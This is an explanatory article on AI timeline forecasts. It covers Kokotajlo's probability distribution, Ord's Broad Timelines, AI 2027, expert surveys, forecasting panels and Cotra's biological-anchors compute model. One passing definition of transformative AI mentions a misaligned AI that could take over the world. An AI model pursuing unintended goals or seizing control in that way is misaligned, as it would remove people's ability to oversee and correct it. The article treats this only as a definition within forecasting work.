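# Forecasting AI timelines with probabilities and planning for many possible timelines

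## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what is the alternative?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies all publish such estimates. Some are based on surveys, some on models that extrapolate computing power or test results, and some are part of a detailed story, of which AI 2027 is the best known. Careful forecasters give a probability for each year instead of a single date, because nobody has enough evidence to name the year.

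In a separate tradition of planning, analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, and elsewhere describe many possible futures and look for plans that would work acceptably in most of them. They can do this without predicting when something will happen or agreeing on how likely each future is.

### One forecast, several dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes his probabilities for when AI will reach several levels of capability. The philosopher Toby Ord's main example in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) is Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

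Kokotajlo's forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100 percentage points among the coming years, the far future and never. Plotted by year, it rises steeply, peaks early and then falls slowly. The peak is the mode, the single most likely date, which is 2028. The median is 2030, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. His 80% interval starts in 2027, when the probability that the milestone has arrived reaches 10%, and ends some time after 2050, when it reaches 90%.

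The mode comes before the median because the curve is lopsided. AI of this kind can't arrive in the past, but it could be delayed by decades. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he thinks such AI probably won't have arrived by then, giving it only a 27% chance.

So a journalist could fairly describe the same curve by writing that Kokotajlo expects such AI in 2028, that he expects it in 2030, or that he expects it some time in the next 25 years. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the present one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but the odds against it are still nearly two to one. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast, but is better than what the policymaker would take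 from "4 years", which nearly everyone would read as three to five.

The far end of the interval is less reliable than the rest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave about a 6% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do almost everything) will still not exist in 2050. If he meant the same milestone, his 90% date would fall before 2050 rather than after it. He offered the figure in passing, and it makes little difference to the years most people are planning for.

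Confusing the mode with the median has already produced bad reporting. The year in AI 2027's title was roughly its authors' modal year. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that when it released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared that old mode with the new model's output at median settings. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. His median did move back by two to three years, but he had never been confident of 2027.

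His forecasts have changed again since Ord wrote. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his and his colleagues' medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August. It also clarified that, from then on, the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. A reader who wants to know when such AI will arrive has to account for the chance of a slowdown separately.

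Most people have not worked out a probability for every year, so survey researchers have to build a full curve from a few answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to those points, and then averaged the curves. Where people disagree, the average is broader than a typical individual's curve. Ord thinks each of us should hold a broad distribution too, because informed people differ so much.

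### What the date refers to

A forecast date means little without a milestone, and forecasters use several. The big surveys use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and Grace and colleagues both define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later survey, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so HLMI could arrive while most people still had their jobs.

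An older questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also uses the term HLMI but sets a much lower bar, a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The newer definition covers every task instead of most professions and adds a condition about cost, so the HLMI dates from the two questionnaires refer to different events.

Definitions that look equivalent can produce very different forecasts. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second event should follow soon after the first. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts are 69 years apart. How they asked the questions may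 explain the gap as much as what respondents believe.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, set the threshold at an impact at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ord means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). His median for this is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Effects on that scale may need factories, customers and laws as well as capable AI, so a forecaster could without contradiction give transformative AI a later date than HLMI.

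The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower ones. One is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Another is TED-AI ("top-human-expert-dominating" AI), the system in Ord's example. In the project's model, TED-AI normally comes later, after AI has also learned to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for the automated coder and December 2030 for TED-AI. His colleague Eli Lifland's medians were 2032 and January 2035. Each forecaster's two dates differ only because they are for differently defined systems.

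Two forecasters may give different dates because they define the milestone differently, because they disagree about when it will arrive, or both. Ord compares Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Much of that gap must be real disagreement, because Erdil's milestone is not obviously harder to reach than Amodei's, but nobody can tell how much without first converting the two forecasts to the same milestone.

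Vague terms also become more of a problem as the technology they describe gets closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the day they enter it, but once they are in thin mist they can argue for an hour about whether they have. He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI.

### Time horizon and effective compute

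The models that produce these dates often use a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the working time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on coding tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach a required length. Growing from h today to a required H takes d × log₂(H/h) months. For example, going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes roughly seven doublings. At four months per doubling, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026, that is 28 months.

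H is hard to estimate because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In the April update, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate for H from three years to one (at 80% success) because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him. Under the simple formula, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and its new methods need only a third as much power to reach a given ability, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Measuring the gain from better algorithms requires a test of ability, so a figure for effective compute is only as reliable as the test. The AI Futures Project now doubts that a single number for training compute still captures what a model can do.

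### A distribution, a story and a set of scenarios

Kokotajlo's curve covers every date but doesn't describe how events would unfold. AI 2027 follows the world month by month along a single path, which splits in two near the end, and gives a date for every step. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. For instance, the team had to give their fictional AIs specific goals, and they chose a hypothesis that Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He would not be surprised if such details turned out to be wrong, and those errors would tell us little about whether the team was right about the broad course of events.

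Planners use the word "scenario" in yet another sense. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a set of plausible, contrasting futures that helps decision-makers consider a wider range of conditions than they otherwise would. For AI, such a set might include one future in which machines take over AI research within two years, another in which progress stalls until the 2040s, and another in which capable systems exist but regulators keep them out of most workplaces. The planner doesn't assign probabilities to these futures or claim that they cover every possibility. Lempert and colleagues admit that the choice of a few scenarios to represent all the rest can look arbitrary or biased.

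A planner could include AI 2027 in such a set alongside slower futures, and it would then not be a forecast. Ord complains that many newspapers instead reported this illustrative story as a precise prediction.

### Do decisions need odds?

RAND's analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how actions lead to results, or the probabilities of future events. They think that using probabilities in these situations does more harm than good. Many writers add disagreement about the values at stake to the definition. The disagreement between Amodei and Erdil is enough to show that AI timelines qualify. Ord also calls timelines "deeply uncertain", but he uses the phrase more loosely and is willing to put a probability on every year.

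For decisions under deep uncertainty, Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. For example, a ministry that can't tell whether advanced AI is two years away or twenty might hire and train its own technical staff. An emergency programme would be better if AI is two years away, and a new university department would be better if it is twenty, but the staff would help somewhat in either case. RAND's method for finding such plans, robust decision making, uses a computer model to test candidate plans under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.

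Defenders of probabilities can reply that plans compete for the same money and people. Anyone who divides a budget between preparing for 2028 and preparing for 2045 is implicitly weighting the two dates, and stating a probability at least lets other people dispute the weights. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for building its model, which makes explicit a weighing of considerations that its forecasters would otherwise do in their heads. Probabilities can also settle a particular choice by allowing a calculation that a list of possible futures would not. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so he estimates that a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

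Lempert and colleagues accept that predicting first and acting second works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they argue, people dispute the projection instead of discussing what to do, or they pick a plan that suits the projection but fails when the future turns out differently. Decision-makers who have seen predictions go wrong may also discount the whole analysis, including the useful parts. The changes in Kokotajlo's median give this worry some support. It moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 over a year, then moved a year and a half earlier in three months. He could fairly answer that he was responding to evidence and that all of those dates lie inside his 80% interval.

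That answer makes the disagreement about the probabilities within the interval. If 28% for this presidential term and 35% for the next are informative, a planner who ignores them loses a guide to how much early preparation is worthwhile. But the AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. For that reason, a planner might keep the range of dates and leave out the probabilities.

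## What dates do experts give when asked?

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four rounds of a survey that asks researchers who publish on AI nearly the same questions each time. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the first round and by 2042 in the latest. Individual forecasts varied widely, and in each round respondents also gave a second date, decades later, for nearly the same event.

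### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the first round of the survey. Grace and four co-authors tried to reach everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 1,634 researchers, and 352 took part, a response rate of 21%. The invitation didn't mention the survey's topic, because people with strong views about the future of AI might be more likely to answer. The team also kept the survey to twelve minutes and offered payment.

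They then looked up public information on the people who had answered and on 399 who hadn't. The respondents were somewhat more junior (8.6 years in the field on average, against 11.1) and less cited. This probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. The team could not rule out bias from differences they hadn't measured.

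As in the 2023 survey, the team fitted a curve to each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. They used gamma curves, which start at zero and can have a long tail, and chose the one with the smallest squared distance from each person's points. The survey's 50% date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, and it need not match any respondent's own 50% date. If half the respondents thought HLMI 90% likely by 2050 and the other half thought it 10% likely, the survey's 50% date would be 2050.

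Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, and the team could have made other choices at both steps. For instance, a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't properly represent the forecast of someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

The average curve reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45, which gives the date of 2061. For automating all occupations, it reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122, which is usually rounded to 120.

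The respondents disagreed widely, and their answers differed most clearly by where they had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian graduates were by then studying or working elsewhere, so differences in research culture between the two regions can't fully explain the gap. The gap remained after the team adjusted for seniority, citations, gender and the wording of the question.

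The Asian and North American graduates nearly agreed about truck driving (10.2 and 10.6 years, respectively) but were 64 years apart on the automation of all jobs. The team reported these differences without explaining them. The 45-year figure therefore depends on who was in the sample. With more American and fewer Chinese respondents, the same method would have given a later date.

Most respondents seem not to have known how much their forecasts differed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

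### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The team asked half of the people who received the HLMI question how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years.

The two forms of the question should give the same result. Somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 40 years. The group asked the first question gave a median answer of 40 years, but the group asked the second gave a median of only 30%.

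On most of the other questions, including those about folding laundry or writing pop songs, people asked for a probability by a fixed year were also more sceptical than people asked for a year at a fixed probability. AI Impacts had seen the same effect in earlier trials on paid online workers, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. Psychologists who study forecasting had documented it too, but had not established which way of asking gives more accurate predictions. The team therefore averaged the two, which is a reasonable compromise, though there is no evidence that the truth lies in between.

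This matters for comparisons with other surveys, which mostly asked for the year. The median respondent in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The comparable even-odds date from Grace's 2016 survey is 2057, not 2061. Some of the remaining gap is expected because Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar for HLMI. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh used a question almost identical to Grace's and got 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, so the 2016 result was not peculiar to machine learning researchers.

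### Asking about tasks or asking about jobs

The second wording effect is much larger. Most respondents read the definition of HLMI, which is about tasks, and answered immediately. The rest first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be replaced. They then gave dates for all occupations.

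Among those who had to give years, the median dates for even odds were:

| Milestone | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| One of the last occupations to go | 100 |
| All occupations | 90 |
| Every task (HLMI), asked directly | 40 |

These numbers can't all be right, because jobs consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet people asked directly about HLMI expected it ten years before the others expected machines to replace AI researchers alone. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median chance that all occupations would be automatable by then was 0.01%, a thousand times smaller.

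Going through jobs one by one may bring to mind difficult cases that people overlook when they hear "every task", in which case the later dates are better considered. The word "occupation" may also make people think of customers, licences and trade unions, even though the question is only about what machines could do. If so, the earlier dates are closer to what the survey was meant to measure. The survey wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

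The team had expected the wording to matter, and tried a third approach that didn't ask for a date for human-level AI. Respondents said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If a subfield had covered a quarter of the distance in ten years, it would need another thirty at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested this method, and had found that it gave much later dates than asking directly.

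### From 2061 to 2042

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For six years the HLMI date hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 in which the combined forecast was also 2060, for machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do. Some of the people surveyed in 2016 were asked again, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. These same researchers now expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had before, though.

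The 50% date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in that period, but Grace and colleagues had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, so the two rounds did not sample exactly the same population. The 10% date moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. In both years the average researcher gave HLMI a small but real chance of arriving within the decade, and the forecasts changed mostly for the decades after that.

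AI Impacts sent out the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 18 in the eight years since the first survey. Eight years of that 27-year drop were due to the passage of time, and the other 19 to a change of opinion.

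The gap between the dates experts give under the two wordings narrowed from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024, but it is still about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI date over those eight years. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date is reporting the answer to only one of the two questions.

The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the dates too early. The survey team thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team draws names. If these people expect faster progress, as their chief executives do, the dates would be too late. Grace argues in AI Impacts'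 *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and that the team may have contributed by describing it too briefly.

A simpler problem is that the data are old. The respondents answered in December 2024, before anyone had seen the AI models of 2025 and 2026. The forecast date had already moved by 13 years in 14 months, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now.

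### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 round, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

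Both dates assume that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The Institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. A person who holds both median views therefore gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence. That person's overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which must be some time after 2050.

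The definition is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is hard to say whether this is a higher bar than HLMI, which also covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper, but has no 90th-percentile requirement. Like Grace's later question, the definition is about occupations. The panel's 2050 falls between her two dates, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, so we can't conclude that either group of experts is more cautious.

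The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel for shorter-range forecasts, including when an AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's test. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened in April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which requires a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only one and a quarter more doublings, but the experts' median date for it is at least three years later. These medians come from separate questions, and perhaps no single expert holds both views, but together they imply that progress will soon slow sharply. A forecaster who doesn't expect that slowdown has a reason to put AGI earlier than the panel does.

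Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them at any time, give earlier dates. In July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stricter "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Both medians were later than in August 2025, but the stricter question's date was still about ten years earlier than the HLMI date in Grace's latest survey. Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and their two milestones differ from hers and from each other, so the comparison shows how widely published dates vary but provides little evidence about which are right.

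Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but the system didn't have to do every task or be cheaper than a person. The poll is small and deserves little weight as a forecast. More than half of the respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which suggests that they had different things in mind even though the questionnaire defined the term.

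### Are the respondents good at this?

Grace and her co-authors questioned in 2016 how well experts can predict AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. It acknowledges that AI may be even harder to predict, since progress depends on scientific breakthroughs. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round of the survey also advise caution, because even experts' judgement may not be accurate for something without precedent.

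Building AI systems is a different skill from forecasting when they will reach a given level, and many of the respondents hadn't practised forecasting. In 2016, a third of them said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. Nobody can check their record on the main question either, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts have not yet had the chance to predict AGI correctly.

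The 2016 team had some reason to hope that expert forecasts would be accurate. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, solar energy and genomics has been surprisingly regular, and AI researchers might be able to extrapolate similar trends in AI. Averages of many people's predictions also tend to be much better than one randomly chosen person's prediction. But averaging helps less here, because it removes errors that point in different directions, and the wording effects push nearly everyone the same way. Ten times as many respondents would make the average for each question more precise, but the two averages would still be fifty years apart.

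For these reasons, the surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of when HLMI will come. They can still show a minister that an adviser is wrong to claim that no serious researcher expects HLMI before 2100, or that the field agrees on 2030. The changes between rounds are also more informative than the dates themselves, because the biases that come from wording should be roughly the same each time. The date moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys that asked nearly identical questions a little over a year apart, so researchers had clearly seen something that surprised them.

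In the 2016 survey, respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, from playing Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems, and expected 20 of them within ten years. That period ended in 2026, so the accuracy of those 20 predictions is now largely known.

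## How did Cotra's 2020 report derive a date from computing power?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, and a later model based on hers gives 2030 when it uses growth rates measured in the early 2020s.

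### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters had used the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how many calculations the brain performs each second, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find when a machine that powerful would be cheap. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution for its arrival that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028.

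Cotra told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that forecasts in this tradition mostly put AGI between 2010 and 2030, which she thought was too soon. They included the computation needed to run a brain-sized program but not the computation needed to find one. A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the right program, and modern AI developers find that program by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Her report was the first thorough public attempt to estimate how much computation training would take. If AGI does arrive around 2030, though, the cruder method will have given the better date, perhaps because its errors cancelled out.

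### How much computation would training take?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train one model that would transform the world if people ran copies of it everywhere. She defined transforming the world as making its economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She measured training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

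Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra started from the brain, the one known example of general intelligence. It has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), which fire about once a second. If each firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than eyes and take more resources to make.

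Three of her six "biological anchors" combine this figure with what researchers knew about training neural networks. For these, the requirement is

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in during a second. D is the number of data points it needs, which grows with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience makes up one data point. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately after each prediction. A program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback from a win or loss, and an animal may live for years before natural selection acts on its behaviour.

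H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to 12 days, and the long from there to 32 years. The midpoint of the long range on a logarithmic scale is about a year. With F at 10¹⁶, that anchor's median of 10³⁷ FLOP implies about 30 trillion data points, each containing a year of experience. A developer would be unlikely to train a model that way if a method using less compute worked, but Cotra could not rule out that some abilities, such as learning new skills efficiently, require it.

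The other three anchors use biology more directly. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher. Epoch AI's summary of the report explains that a requirement near the raw figure would have meant that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had a good chance of being transformative. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

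| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines had always needed more practice at a task than people do, and the genome anchor little weight because nobody builds models like that. She also gave less weight to the cheapest possibilities across the board, arguing that if $1 million were enough to train transformative AI, somebody would probably have done it already.

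### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra extended three trends from 2025 to 2100. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years before eventually leveling off. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

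Multiplying the three gives A(Y), the effective compute that a developer could afford in year Y, measured in FLOP at 2020 efficiency. If R is the uncertain training requirement, then

P(transformative AI by year Y) = P(R ≤ A(Y))

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. By 2030, after four halvings of the price, it would buy 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Spending would have grown to about $5.7 billion, enough for 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms had also improved sixteenfold, this would be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Only the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, has a median below that figure. The short-horizon median is almost 700 times higher. Cotra's full model gives a probability of about 8% for 2030 because each anchor is a broad distribution, and the lower ends of some others also fall below that figure.

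By 2050, with 1% of American GDP at about $500 billion, the same arithmetic gives 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That exceeds the medians of four anchors, whose weights add up to 60%. The full model gives a lower probability, about 47%, because part of the medium-horizon distribution requires more computation than this and Cotra limits how much algorithms can improve.

The model's median was 2052, and it gave a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. The model estimates the chance that the computation will be affordable. She used this as a stand-in for the chance that transformative AI will exist, because she saw reasons it could come earlier (several specialised systems might do the job together) and reasons it could come later (developers might lack the right training data).

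Her answers depended heavily on the settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her best guess with the conservative and aggressive versions she also published. The conservative version has a median of 2090 and gives a 2% chance by 2036, while the aggressive one has a median of 2040 and gives a 45% chance by 2036.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and said she expected these numbers to be volatile.

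Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. That work is largely programming, which has plenty of training data and quick feedback, so the short horizon also became more plausible. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from forecasting a less demanding milestone.

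She had also found that computation in 2020, her starting point, was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. While all three of her trends continue, affordable effective compute doubles about every nine months, so this correction alone means each level is reached about two and a half years earlier. She had seen deep learning continue to improve with scale, too, and AI had done better on some tests than forecasters expected.

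### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new kind of AI for which the calculation would be irrelevant. There is no obvious reason why the computation needed to train an AI should be close to the total computation done by animals over a billion years of evolution.

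Cotra argued that the obvious alternative, extrapolating from how impressive AI has become, is worse because it requires first deciding how to measure impressiveness. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years from finishing, and others argue that it had solved vision, hearing and language and was nearly done. FLOP are at least measurable, which is a good reason to count them, but it doesn't show that we can work out from the brain how many a machine will need.

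The estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude, so the answer could depend heavily on how they are weighted, which Cotra called the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise. When she gave every anchor the same weight, the median hardly moved. The simplified arithmetic above shows why. With 15% on each of the six anchors, the four that are affordable by 2050 still add up to 60%. But the figure for 2030 triples, from 5% to 15%, because the lifetime anchor now has three times the weight. The choice of weights therefore matters little for the median but a lot for the near-term probabilities, which Cotra and Open Philanthropy cared about more.

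The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that his main criticism was of the "ecumenical" approach, Cotra's weighted mixture of the anchors. A mixture makes sense if one anchor is right and we don't know which. If every anchor is partial evidence about the same quantity, the usual Bayesian method gives more weight to the more precise estimates and produces a narrower distribution than any single anchor does. But the anchors contradict each other so badly that a narrow answer would be hard to believe.

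Yudkowsky also thought the date looked suspicious. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) quotes his prediction that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate showing that AGI is 30 years away. Thirty years is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to be interesting but too far away to check. Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a dialogue, in which Open Philanthropy's side replies that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, the method would not give "30 years" whenever anyone used it, and the 30-year gap was a coincidence of when Cotra did the work, though 2050 could still be wrong.

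### Bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still found the model useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that will obviously matter, such as the difficulty of setting up training for some tasks. Karnofsky also didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI by the brute-force method the model describes.

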